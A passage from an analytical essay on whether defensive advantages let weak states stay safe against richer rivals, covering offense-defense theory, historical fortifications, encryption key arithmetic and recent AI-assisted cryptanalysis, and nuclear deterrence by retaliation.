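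Railroads help an attacker gather its armies quickly, as they did for Prussia against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, but they favor the defender once the invasion is under way. The invader leaves its own railheads behind as it advances, while the defender falls back on lines that still work. In September 1914 the German right wing approached the Marne on foot, and France brought troops from the other end of the front by train to meet it.

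Better guns and rifles helped defenders, as expected, on the Western Front for most of the First World War, but armies with much the same weapons broke through repeatedly on the longer and more thinly held Eastern Front. In the spring of 1940, France and its allies had about as many tanks as Germany, some with thicker armor, although the tank is reputed to have given attackers back the advantage that year. Three years later, at Kursk, Soviet defenders used tanks together with mines and anti-tank guns to stop a German armored offensive.

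Lieber concludes that technology can occasionally favor offense or defense, but that beliefs about a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. The second claim challenges the theory's account of why wars start. A weaker side has more reason to worry that technology favors defense only occasionally. If the same invention helps the attacker in one campaign and the defender in the next, a government cannot assume that buying a supposedly defensive weapon raises B.

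Lynn-Jones accepts that weapons are often hard to classify as offensive or defensive, but denies that the theory depends on classifying them. A few cases are clear, such as bridging equipment, which is mainly useful for crossing rivers inside someone else's country. He credits this example to George Quester, another offense-defense theorist. In his view, the balance depends on whether a technology reduces the resources needed for attack by more than it reduces those needed for defense. Tanks can have this effect even though both attackers and defenders use them. This reply seems right, but it makes the balance harder to estimate, because a government has to work out how each weapon affects a whole campaign and cannot rely on a list of offensive and defensive weapons.

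Lieber's cases also do not address geography. Blagden points out that even offensive realists, the school around Mearsheimer that thinks states should seek as much power as they can get, rely on a version of the offense-defense balance they dismiss. They use the "stopping power of water", the difficulty of crossing an ocean, to explain why no state dominates the world. Lieber's argument therefore matters much less to a small state behind a wide strait than to one on an open plain that hoped better weapons would make up for its lack of a natural barrier.

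### How an army uses what it has

In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) keeps the idea of a balance but argues that how hard it is to attack depends mainly on strategic and tactical choices. He argues that a theory built on these choices outperforms the orthodox theory, which is built on technology. He calls these choices force employment, meaning the doctrine by which an army uses its troops and weapons in battle. In his later book, *Military Power* (2004), he argues that force employment matters as much to victory and defeat as the size of the armies and the sophistication of their weapons.

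Biddle's argument starts from the firepower of about 1900, which killed great numbers of troops who crossed open ground in dense formations. Better guns have since made this worse. Armies learned to survive through a set of methods he calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use folds in the ground for cover, and advance in small groups while other troops and artillery fire at the defenders to keep their heads down. Defenders also hide and disperse. They place positions in depth, one behind another, and hold back reserves to counterattack wherever the enemy gets through.

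An attacker loses strength at each position in a deep defense and then meets fresh troops, while a shallow defense has nothing behind its front line once the attacker breaks through. B can therefore be high or low for the same two armies on the same ground, depending on how the defender arranges its forces and whether the attacker has mastered the methods for approaching them.

Two battles in Biddle's book illustrate the point because technology and numbers would predict the wrong result in both. In March 1918 Germany attacked the British near Saint-Quentin with almost no tanks and the kinds of weapons that had produced more than three years of stalemate. The British had packed too many troops into the forward positions, and the Germans advanced about 40 miles. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks after one of the heaviest air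 bombardments of the war. The Germans had arranged their defenses in depth, with reserves in the rear, and stopped the attack after about seven miles.

Two battles cannot show how much force employment matters in general, and an author can choose cases that support the argument. Still, these two are hard to explain if weapons and numbers decide who wins.

Biddle's theory is partly good news for the weak. Digging, hiding and dispersing cost little compared with aircraft, and they reduce the harm that a richer enemy's better weapons can do. But they take years of training and require junior officers who can act without orders, whom a government afraid of its own army may not want. Depth is also a problem for a small country. A belt of defenses 50 kilometers deep is a modest part of Russia but half of a country 100 kilometers across, and a government that defends this way concedes the people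 living in the belt to the enemy for as long as the fighting lasts.

Force employment is also harder to observe in peacetime than equipment. Analysts can count tanks from satellite photographs, but the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, describes assessments of force employment as subjective because they rest on tactics, doctrine, skill, experience, morale and leadership. If Biddle is right that force employment matters most, a government knows least about the most important part of B, in its rival's army and perhaps in its own.

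### Clever attackers

Jonathan Shimshoni took the emphasis on choice further in *Technology, Military Advantage, and World War I: A Case for Military Entrepreneurship* (1990/91). He argued that good armies look for a combination of technology, doctrine and war plans that gives them an advantage over a particular enemy, much as a business looks for a gap in a market, rather than accepting the balance they find. The enemy then looks for an answer, so on this view any advantage of the defense is temporary.

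Israel had a defensive advantage on the Suez Canal before the 1973 war. A sand rampart stood behind the water, and Israeli planners expected an attacker to need a day or more to cut through it with explosives and bulldozers. Egyptian engineers used high-pressure water pumps instead and opened the first gaps within hours.

Glaser and Kaufmann can answer Shimshoni by pointing to their definition of the balance, which assumes that both sides use their forces as well as possible. If a better plan of attack exists, the balance already takes it into account. The rampart at the canal had always been vulnerable to pumps, so Egypt's use of them did not change the balance. Israel had overestimated the rampart. Defenders can be clever too, so it would be unfair to count only the attacker's cleverness.

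This reply defends the concept but is less useful to anyone who relies on it. A government cannot calculate B under optimal play unless it can think of the best attack, and it may be hurt by one it did not think of. A richer rival also has an advantage in finding attacks. With twenty times the income, it can pay several teams to work on breaching the same rampart and needs only one to succeed. It can then choose to attack in a year when it has a way through and the defender has no counter. A weaker side should probably also allow for its own mistakes, which gives a lower figure than the B in the definition.

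Critics also object that defense always has the advantage, so the balance cannot explain why some periods are more violent than others. Even if B is always above 1, a weaker side still needs to know whether it is 3 or 30, which the objection does not address.

### What the statistical tests measure

Several scholars have tried to settle the dispute by counting wars. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, modeled the number of conflicts over time across the whole international system. They tested whether shifts in the balance changed the number of wars and militarized disputes (cases where one state threatens, displays or uses force against another), and whether the balance explained conflict better than rival theories. The results cast doubt on both claims, and other theories had important explanatory power.

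James Fearon tested the theory in a 1995 conference paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, which Lynn-Jones lists among the studies that concluded that the theory fails. Van Evera surveyed much of the same history but concluded that the theory has wide explanatory range. According to Lynn-Jones, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued at a Harvard conference in 2000 that the theory should be abandoned because it lacked empirical support.

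These results count against using the balance as a general explanation of war, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that strong defenses protect weak states. Suppose that B rises from 2 to 5 for every pair of hostile states. Under the safety condition, only pairs in which the attacker would spend between 2 and 5 times as much as the defender change from unsafe to safe. Pairs in which the attacker would spend no more than the defender were already safe, and pairs in which it would spend ten times as much remain unsafe. If few pairs fall between 2 and 5, the total number of wars will barely change, even if the condition is exactly right and a few states survive because of the stronger defenses.

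A count of wars also leaves out conquests that meet no resistance. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave in to Soviet ultimatums without fighting in June 1940, and the Soviet Union had annexed all three by August.

Blagden also argues that in every recorded war, at least one side thought its chances were good enough to gamble. The borders with the most convincing defenses may have had no wars, in which case they provide no battles from which to estimate B. He proposes treating the balance as an influence on whether a state that already has reasons to attack does so, and dropping the claim that it causes war by itself. Testing this would require finding states that wanted to attack and comparing those that did with those that held back, which is much harder than counting wars by year.

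Tests may also miss a real effect if researchers assume that every shift toward attack makes war more likely. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, harm first grows and then shrinks as attack gets easier. If the same happens in practice, these tests could average the two opposite effects and find nothing.

Karen Ruth Adams came closer to the question of survival in *Attack and Conquer?* (2003/04), which covers 1800 to 1997. She studied how often states were conquered as well as attacked, and she treated deterrence as a third possibility beside offense and defense, since a state that cannot stop an attack may still be able to punish it. The theory did reasonably well for great powers but not for lesser states.

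This result is a problem for the claim that defense can replace power, because lesser states are the ones that would need it to. There are at least two possible explanations. Defensive advantages may not help small states at all. Or past advantages may have been large enough to matter between great powers, whose resources were within a factor of two or three of each other, but too small to matter at ten or twenty to one. The safety condition predicts the second pattern. Adams's result fits that pattern, but she did not set out to test it, and a single label for a whole period's technology is a poor guide to conditions on any particular small country's border.

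### Who pays for a wrong estimate

A narrower version of the idea survives the critics' objections. Some countries are harder to invade than others for the same money, and a competent military staff can roughly estimate how much harder if it specifies who is attacking, what they want to take and when. Blagden ties the balance to a mission, a place and a moment in much the same way. The estimate will have a wide margin of error because it depends on the untested skill of armies and on secret plans. There is probably no useful figure for the balance of a whole era, and no list of defensive weapons that will shift it toward defense.

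Suppose the small state, with its $50 billion economy, thinks B is about 6 but could be from 3 to 12. Its rival is willing to spend 4 percent of its $1 trillion economy, or $40 billion. The table shows what each side must spend to reach the line between success and failure, before any extra margin for luck.

| If B is really | Small state must spend, to hold against $40 billion | Rival must spend, to overcome a defense of $6.7 billion |
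|---|---|---|
| 12 | $3.3 billion (7% of income) | $80 billion (8% of income) |
| 6 | $6.7 billion (13%) | $40 billion (4%) |
| 3 | $13.3 billion (27%) | $20 billion (2%) |

Uncertainty about B is a far heavier burden for the small state than for its richer rival. If the small state spends for its best estimate of B, it pays 13 percent of its income and falls if B turns out to be 3. To be safe across the whole range, it must pay 27 percent every year. The rival can cover the whole range against a $6.7 billion defense with 8 percent of its income, and it needs to spend that only if it decides to attack.

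The small state and its rival also stand to lose different things if they misjudge the balance. The rival loses an army and some prestige, but it learns a good deal about the defense and can attack again in five years, by which time a small state that misjudged may no longer exist. The rival can also test the defense at limited risk by seizing an island or a border district and watching how the defenders respond, while the small state has no comparable test. Lynn-Jones thinks one practical use of the theory is to keep governments from being too confident of winning a defensive war when attack is relatively strong, a warning that matters most to those that could not survive the mistake.

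Even if a small state estimates the balance correctly, it may still be attacked, because the rival acts on its own estimate. Lynn-Jones observes that states often exaggerate the strength of the offense. If B is really 6 and the rival believes it is 3, the rival may attack with $25 billion, expecting to win, and fail. The small state keeps its independence, but the war is fought in its towns. It could try to correct the rival's belief by showing how strong its defenses are, but revealing too much about how it plans to fight would also help the rival look for a way around them.

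## Defensive weapons, cheap weapons and who can afford them

A defense with a high B does not help a small state that cannot afford it. If covering its whole border costs $25 billion a year, half its income, the small state has to go without. Its rival, which already spends $30 billion a year on its forces, could buy the same protection out of that budget.

Whether a technology favors defense and whether a poor party can afford it are therefore separate matters, and all four combinations exist.

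| | Favors defense | Favors attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly** | Stone castles. A few dozen men could hold one against many times their number, but only kings, great lords and rich towns could build one. | Siege artillery. Heavy guns broke castle walls, and few people besides kings could pay for them. |
| **Cheap** | Encryption. A phone can scramble a message in a fraction of a second, and no government can recover it by guessing the key. | Hand grenades. A small workshop can make them, and they are good for clearing trenches and buildings that someone else holds. |

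### Orwell's rule

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), the English writer George Orwell wrote that a great deal depended on how difficult the bomb was to make, which newspapers had hardly discussed. He argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend toward despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. Tanks, battleships and bombers need huge factories, which only a few governments control. Almost any country could produce muskets, and Orwell thought they made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complicated, but scores of countries could make them, smugglers could carry them, and they used little ammunition.

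By this rule the bomb would make the strong stronger, since only three or four countries had the industry to build it. Orwell expected two or three super-states to agree tacitly never to use it on one another and to threaten only people who could not retaliate. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have led to barbarism, but might also have ended the police state.

Orwell counts rifles as democratic weapons because poor people can get them, and he does not consider whether a weapon favors attack or defense. He allows for exceptions and adds that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

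His own examples show how much depends on that condition. He names the Boers, Abyssinians and Moroccans among the peoples whose rifles let them fight for independence, sometimes with success. The Boers won several battles against Britain but lost their republics in 1902. Ethiopia, then also known as Abyssinia, beat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 but fell to Italy in 1936, when the Italians brought aircraft and poison gas. In Morocco, fighters from the Rif mountains destroyed a Spanish army in 1921 but surrendered five years later to a much larger French and Spanish force. In all three wars, the weaker side held off a richer enemy with cheap weapons until that enemy spent more or found a way to counter them, so at best the weapons made its safety partly independent of relative power.

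### Castles and cannon

Edward I of England spent roughly £15,000 on the castle and town walls of Conwy after he conquered north Wales in the 1280s, enough to pay for about 1.8 million days of unskilled labor at two pence a day. His castles were very strong defenses. In 1403 and 1404, a garrison of about thirty men held another of them, Caernarfon, against a Welsh uprising with French support. But Edward built the castles to hold down a country he had just taken, and they gave the defensive advantage to him rather than the weaker side because he could afford them.

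Elsewhere in Europe, lords used castles to defy kings. A lord with a strong castle could refuse a royal order and wait behind his walls until the king's army ran out of food or money. Castles therefore protected lords against stronger kings, but they did not protect peasants, who could not afford castles and whom the lords could rule much as they liked. Orwell's rule needs adjusting to fit this, because costly castles gave independence to everyone rich enough to build one instead of concentrating all power in one ruler.

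Heavy cannon made it more expensive to stay independent. When the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II attacked Constantinople in 1453, his largest gun was the work of Orban, a Hungarian cannon founder. Orban had first offered his services to the Byzantine emperor, who could not pay him. In 1464 Edward IV's guns forced the surrender of Bamburgh, the first castle in England to fall to artillery.

The sociologist Charles Tilly counted some five hundred more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. He argued that the cost of war pushed rulers to build tax offices and bureaucracies that small units could not match. The timing makes it hard to credit cannon with creating the modern state. Hundreds of small German states survived three centuries of siege guns, protected partly by the law of the Holy Roman Empire and partly by rivalry among larger powers, and most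 of them disappeared only in Napoleon's time.

Defense also recovered when Italian engineers replaced tall, thin walls with low, thick ramparts and angled bastions, from which defenders could fire along every stretch of wall. Cannon could no longer breach a wall in an afternoon, and sieges again took months. But this improvement in defense was not enough to save the small republic of Siena. Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) describes how the city began an ambitious program of new fortifications in 1553. The works were unfinished when the attack came, and they had cost so much that Siena had no money left for an army to relieve the siege. It surrendered in 1555.

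Dutch towns did better against Spain, a far larger power, a few decades later. They built their ramparts largely of earth, which cost less than stone and absorbed cannonballs well, and they could flood the surrounding fields. Alkmaar held out in 1573, and in 1575 the Spanish crown suspended payments to its creditors. The Dutch were few but not poor, so their success does not show that anyone could have done the same. But it suggests that a weak side can gain more from a cheaper way to build the same defense than from a better defense.

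### Muskets and mass armies

The weapons Orwell describes help ordinary people by making revolt possible. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski offered another explanation in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He argued that inequality tends to shrink when a larger share of the population serves in the armed forces, because rulers who need many soldiers have to give them something in return. On this account, peasants gain from the musket even without revolting, as long as the king needs them as soldiers.

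Cheap muskets alone did not have this effect. Eighteenth-century Russia armed hundreds of thousands of conscripted serfs with them and remained an autocracy. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied army sizes in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railroads made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by moving and feeding enormous forces, and that weapons able to strike precisely from a distance made such armies less attractive in the late twentieth. They found little sign that the French Revolution was a turning point. A railroad network is very expensive, so the price of the soldier's own weapon seems to matter less than Orwell thought, and the ruler's need for soldiers seems to matter more.

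Another drawback of cheap weapons for a small state is that its rival can buy them too. If every citizen gets a rifle, a country of 60 million has 20 times as many rifles as a country of three million. Cheap weapons narrow the gap between states only if something, such as a mountain pass, limits how many the larger side can use at once, or if the weapons help defenders more than invaders.

### A shield only the strong can buy

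A defense that only a stronger rival can afford may leave a small state worse off than if nobody had invented it. Fear of retaliation helps restrain strong states, and a good enough defense removes that fear.

Jervis generally thinks that states cooperate more easily when they are hard to conquer, but he makes an exception for a state that is invulnerable because it is more powerful than most others. Its security, he writes, "provides a base from which it can exploit others". A state that would lose little if relations broke down gives its neighbors little assurance that it will behave well, so they become more fearful and buy more arms. He would prefer a state to be able to survive being cheated but still have much to lose from a long war, because its invulnerability is then mostly passive and cannot be used to threaten others.

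The US national missile defense system has interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small attack of the kind North Korea could launch. An interceptor cannot destroy a city, so by the usual test it is a defensive weapon. But a country that relies on a few missiles to deter an American attack has to worry that the interceptors will shoot them down.

The worry is greatest if the stronger side strikes first, because its defenses work much better against retaliation by the few surviving missiles than against a full attack. Suppose the small state has ten missiles and its rival has twenty interceptors, each with a 60 percent chance of stopping its target. If the small state launches all ten, the rival can send two interceptors against each. Each missile then has a 16 percent chance of getting past both, so 1.6 missiles get through on average, which few governments would accept. Now suppose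 the rival attacks first and destroys eight of the ten on the ground. It can send ten interceptors against each of the two survivors, and the chance that at least one gets through falls to about one in 5,000.

These figures assume that interceptors fail independently. Real ones may fail together, for instance if the same decoy fools them all, so a cautious government should not trust the one-in-5,000 figure. The small state could also hide its missiles or build more. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union took the danger seriously enough to limit missile defenses by treaty in 1972. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

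### The arithmetic of a key

Encryption is the strongest challenge to the view that safety always depends on power, because it costs almost nothing and lets a single person resist a state. An encryption program scrambles a message with a key, which is a secret number, and anyone without the key must find it to read the message. A 128-bit key has 128 binary digits, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

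Imagine a government with a billion computers, each testing a trillion keys a second. Together they test 10^21 keys a second. On average they find the right key after trying half of them:

2^127 ÷ 10^21 ≈ 1.7 × 10^17 seconds ≈ 5.4 billion years

A government twenty times richer could buy twenty times as many computers and finish in 270 million years. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of possible keys, so the defender can cancel that advantage by adding five bits, which multiplies the number by 32. In practice, the defender would move from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit one. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of this type, scrambles data in 10 rounds with the shorter key and 14 with the longer. The longer key therefore takes about 40 percent more computing to use, but it multiplies the attacker's work by 3.4 × 10^38.

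Encryption gives the defender a greater advantage than any fortress has. B is so large, and the defender can raise it so easily, that in practice security doesn't depend on relative power when the attacker has to guess the key. But mathematicians may find a faster method than guessing, or the attacker may get the message some other way.

### Shortcuts and the discoveries of 2026

AES requires both parties to hold the same key. People who have never met can agree on one with public-key cryptography, in which each person publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. Public-key systems depend on mathematical problems that are easy to create and hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Attackers have much better methods for this than trying every possibility, so an RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to match the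 strength of a 128-bit AES key. Newer systems based on elliptic curves need only 256 bits for the same strength. These lengths are based on the best published attacks, and AI models have been finding better ones.

Some AI-assisted results in codebreaking concern systems that careful users had already given up. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number (Ivezic 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In November, Google DeepMind's agents and human cryptographers made it cheaper to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures with them (Kovacs 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). American standards had dropped 1024-bit keys for new signatures more than a decade earlier, and Kovacs reported that keys of at least 2048 bits remained secure.

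The discoveries made public in December are more serious because they affect systems in current use. On December 2, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of today's cryptography. The agencies were ONCD, which works on cyber policy, the NSA, which breaks codes, and CISA, which works on civilian cyber defense. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected systems.

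Outside experts have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's list of algorithms to replace that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and longer RSA keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reported that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one of the standard 256-bit curves is broken. But cryptographers use "broken" for any attack that needs less computation than expected, even if it still needs too much to carry out.

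The replacements appear sound. NIST, the American standards institute, has approved "post-quantum" systems, which use different mathematics and should survive a future quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect these systems, and both companies plan to switch to them by mid-2027. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) explained that separate Anthropic papers weakened the mathematics behind these standards only slightly, in theory, and only against an attacker with a quantum computer.

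AES also remains unbroken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, describes an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview devised on a version of AES reduced from 10 rounds to 7. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it requires the victim to encrypt about 4 × 10^31 messages chosen by the attacker, and it does not work on the full cipher.

The same work shows how quickly a large margin can disappear. HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard, had survived two years of expert review when Mythos found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work required from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that is the difference between 585 years and under five minutes. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's keys would have to double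 in size to restore the intended security. No attacker could have achieved as much by increasing their budget. B for a cipher is therefore an estimate that can drop suddenly.

A weak party can hardly check such estimates for itself. It relies on public review, which has worked well because once anyone publishes a flaw, everyone can change systems. The December findings went first to the US government, and the companies have restricted access to them with good reason, since publishing the methods would help attackers before anyone could upgrade. But one of the agencies that advised everyone to upgrade also breaks codes. As Soghoian points out, only people with access to secrets can tell whether the NSA already knew about the findings.

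Upgrading encryption does not protect messages that an adversary has already collected. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt when they can. Encryption therefore has to hold for as long as the secret matters. A rich state can afford to store a great deal of encrypted data until it is able to decrypt it.

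### Ways around the key

Most attackers look for a way around encryption rather than wait until they can break it. Soghoian writes that the documents Edward Snowden took from the NSA and gave to journalists in 2013 revealed a good deal about hacking, tapping unencrypted traffic and planting backdoors in hardware and standards, but very little about codebreaking. That may be partly because agencies guard codebreaking more closely than anything else, but the documents still show that one of the best-funded codebreakers in the world put a lot of effort into getting around encryption.

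The phone is an obvious target because messages have to be decrypted there to be read. In January 2025 WhatsApp, which encrypts its users' messages, announced that customers of the spyware company Paragon had targeted about 90 people, including journalists. This kind of spyware copies messages from the phone itself, so a longer encryption key doesn't protect against it.

Police can also get around encryption by compromising the service that provides it. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into the servers of EncroChat, which sold encrypted phones popular with criminals, and used them to send spyware to the phones. Europol counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests over the next three years. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone service, ANOM, and received a copy of every message its customers sent.

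Governments have been deceived in the same way. For decades more than a hundred countries bought cipher machines from a Swiss company, Crypto AG, without knowing that the CIA and West German intelligence had owned it since 1970 and rigged many of its products. A small state that cannot build its own equipment has to trust the seller, which is often in a richer country.

Even a perfectly encrypted message leaves metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. Police looking for a journalist's source may only need to know that an official called the journalist the night before the story ran. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that the US government kills people based on metadata.

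A state can also use the law to demand access to encrypted data. In Britain, a person who refuses a lawful order to hand over an encryption key can go to prison for two years, or five in cases involving national security. Companies are easier to pressure than individuals because they have staff and income to protect. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British users in February 2025, after reports that the government had secretly ordered it to provide access.

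Finally, attackers can use force to get around encryption. When FBI agents arrested Ross Ulbricht, the founder of the Silk Road drug market, in 2013, they waited until he had opened his laptop in a public library and then grabbed it, so they didn't have to break its encryption. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a founder of a company that makes devices for protecting cryptocurrency keys, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom.

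acoup.blog's *Fireside Friday, February 4, 2022* (2022), a historian's essay on cryptocurrency, gives an older example, piracy in the Mediterranean. Rome tried for decades to suppress it, but the sea was too large to search, and pirates driven from one region moved to another. In 67 BC Pompey received a command over the whole sea and the coast up to 50 miles inland. He went after the pirates' home ports, offered good terms to those who changed sides, and finished in three months. The essay argues that owners of digital assets are in much the same position, because they and the servers they use are somewhere on land. Moving the servers abroad may not help, since a small host country cannot protect them from a great power, and a large one will probably set its own conditions.

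### The cheapest route sets the price

An attacker who can choose among several routes pays only for the cheapest one. Suppose a government can read a dissident's messages by guessing a key for 5.4 billion years, by buying spyware for $50,000, or by threatening the dissident's brother for the cost of a police car's fuel. A longer key raises the cost of only the first route, which the government would not have chosen anyway. The relevant B is therefore the cost of the cheapest remaining route divided by everything the defender has spent.

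Encryption is still worth having, because most ways around it cost money for each victim. Suppose a country of 10 million people gives its police $100 million a year for surveillance, or $10 a person. If nobody encrypts anything, that might be enough to tap the main cables and search everyone's messages. If everyone encrypts and it costs $50,000 to get into a phone, the police can read 2,000 phones a year, or one for every 5,000 people. Nearly everyone is much safer, but not the journalist whom the government most wants to silence, because it would pay $50,000 to get into her phone. Orders to companies can make mass surveillance cheap again, which is probably why governments and technology firms fight over them so hard.

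The ways around a defense also depend on where the attacker has authority. A government can arrest its own citizens but not a foreign ambassador, so sound encryption may protect a small state from its rival better than it protects a dissident from the police.

Castles had the same weakness. The great crusader fortress of Krak des Chevaliers surrendered in 1271 after its defenders received a letter, probably forged by the besiegers, in which their commander gave them permission to surrender. A small state that closes its land border completely is in the same position as a user with a very long key if its rival can still come by sea, by air or through a neighbor's territory. Even if the state closed those routes too, the rival could put pressure on its trade.

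## Retaliation as a substitute for defense

A small state with nuclear weapons can leave part of its border undefended and deter invasion by threatening to destroy the invader's cities. This deterrence by retaliation is the strongest case for safety without superior power, even though no state has a reliable defense against a large nuclear attack.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) distinguishes deterrence from defense. A strong fortification persuades a rival that its attack will fail. A purely deterrent force cannot defeat an attack, but it can inflict punishment that outweighs the attacker's gains.

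### Why the result resembles a strong defense

Jervis argues that nuclear deterrence has much the same effects as a large defensive advantage. Both sides can be secure at once, and cheaply, because each needs only a second-strike force, nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. If one side spends more on ways to destroy the other's weapons, the other can offset this by spending a much smaller amount to protect them. Neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

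Protecting retaliatory weapons costs less than attacking them because the attacker has to destroy almost all of them, while the defender needs only a few to survive. But Jervis's evidence on cost comes from a rich country, the United States, which he notes spent less than 1 percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. In 1978, 1 percent was more than $20 billion. The same share of a small state's $50 billion economy would be $500 million, and a missile costs that state about as much as it costs anyone else.

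### How little a weak state might need

General Pierre Gallois developed the French idea that the weak can deter the strong. According to Fried in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), this idea gave intellectual legitimacy to a small independent nuclear force. President Charles de Gaulle said in 1963 that deterrence is proportional to the stake. On this view, France could deter the Soviet Union without matching its arsenal, by threatening more damage than conquering France was worth. A small country has an advantage here because it is usually worth less to an attacker.

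Waltz applied the same reasoning to China. A 1979 study doubted that China could deter the Soviet Union, because China's missiles were inaccurate, its 80 bombers were obsolete, and Soviet intelligence had almost certainly located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that locating "virtually all" of them was not enough. He asked what objective could be worth risking Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, when the Soviets could not be sure that Moscow would survive.

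The argument can be put as a condition. Let c be the chance that at least one warhead reaches a city, r the chance that the small state's government would actually retaliate, L the attacker's loss if it does, and G the attacker's gain from a successful attack. Attack is not worthwhile if:

c × r × L > G

Relative power does not appear in this condition. A rival with twenty times the income may have more cities, but it still loses one. If losing a city is ten times as bad as winning the war is good, the small state is safe as long as c × r is above 10 percent. According to Kirkus Reviews, Gallois similarly defined dissuasion as the value of the weapons multiplied by the threatened nation's intention to use them.

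### Where the rival's wealth comes back in

The number of weapons matters less than how many would be left after an attack. Albert Wohlstetter made this point in 1958 in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, observing that one outdated bomb could destroy a great many jets and missiles on the ground. Suppose the small state has N warheads, and each has a chance s of surviving a first strike and then reaching its target. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

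c = 1 − (1 − s)^N

| Chance that each warhead survives and gets through | Chance that at least one of 20 gets through | Warheads needed to restore an 88 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 20 |
| 1% | 18% | 210 |
| 0.1% | 2% | about 2,100 |

If each warhead has a 10 percent chance of getting through, twenty warheads are a strong deterrent. At 1 percent, retaliation would still have a nearly one-in-five chance of destroying a city, and the condition holds if the rival puts the chance of retaliation above 55 percent. At 0.1 percent, the condition fails even if retaliation is certain.

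The rival can use its wealth to lower s by buying satellites to find the missiles, more accurate weapons to hit them and interceptors to stop any that survive. Suppose the small state spends $50 million a year on each warhead, including its launcher, crew and hiding places. Twenty warheads then cost $1 billion a year, or 2 percent of the state's income. If the rival spends enough to push s from 10 percent to 1 percent, the small state would need 210 warheads, costing 21 percent of its income, to restore the old level of risk by numbers alone. After another tenfold fall in s, it would have to spend more than twice its income.

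Hiding missiles better would usually be cheaper than building ten times as many. Waltz suggests that a lesser nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let others infer that the true number is higher. That works as long as the rival cannot strike all twenty, but a rich rival probably can if it knows where they are.

The assumption of independence may matter more than any of the numbers. Suppose all twenty launchers rely on the same method of hiding, and there is a 90 percent chance that the rival has discovered it and will destroy them all. Otherwise, all will survive. Each warhead still has a 10 percent chance of survival, but the chance that at least one survives falls from 88 percent to 10. A single submarine carrying every missile has the same weakness, as does a single radio link for launch orders. This is a good reason to own several kinds of launcher, although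 doing so is expensive.

### France before 1974

France built its nuclear force to deter a much stronger enemy, but for years it could not have carried out its threat to retaliate. *Unfit for purpose*, a reassessment of French nuclear weapons between 1956 and 1974, reports that the air staff estimated in 1959 that France would need at least 316 bombers to get past Soviet air defenses alone, while France fielded only 36. After refueling in the air, a Mirage IV bomber was still about 1,350 miles from Moscow and had enough fuel to fly at most 860 miles.

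The reassessment dates a credible French deterrent to 1974 at the earliest, when a third missile submarine allowed France to keep one at sea at all times. That was fourteen years after the first French nuclear test. It also finds that no relevant ally or adversary had believed the earlier threats. This counts against Waltz's view that a weak state need only appear able to retaliate.

The Soviet Union never attacked France in those years, but the United States was also protecting France, so the peace is weak evidence that the French bombers deterred an attack. In private, de Gaulle called the force a "starter" that would pull the Americans into a war. If that was its purpose, France was relying on American power.

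### North Korea and the states without weapons

North Korea's economy is roughly a sixtieth the size of South Korea's and a thousandth the size of America's. If nuclear weapons can protect any state from a much richer enemy, they should protect North Korea, and nobody has invaded it since its first nuclear test in 2006. Park (2025) reports a consensus among experts that North Korea is unlikely to seek war because its opponents are far stronger militarily. The United States and South Korea have not attacked North Korea despite this advantage.

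But nobody invaded North Korea between 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It had an alliance with China and artillery within range of Seoul, and in 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon but held back. North Korea was already deterring attack by threatening a city with conventional weapons. Its nuclear weapons probably add to its safety, above all by putting American cities at risk, but they explain only part of it.

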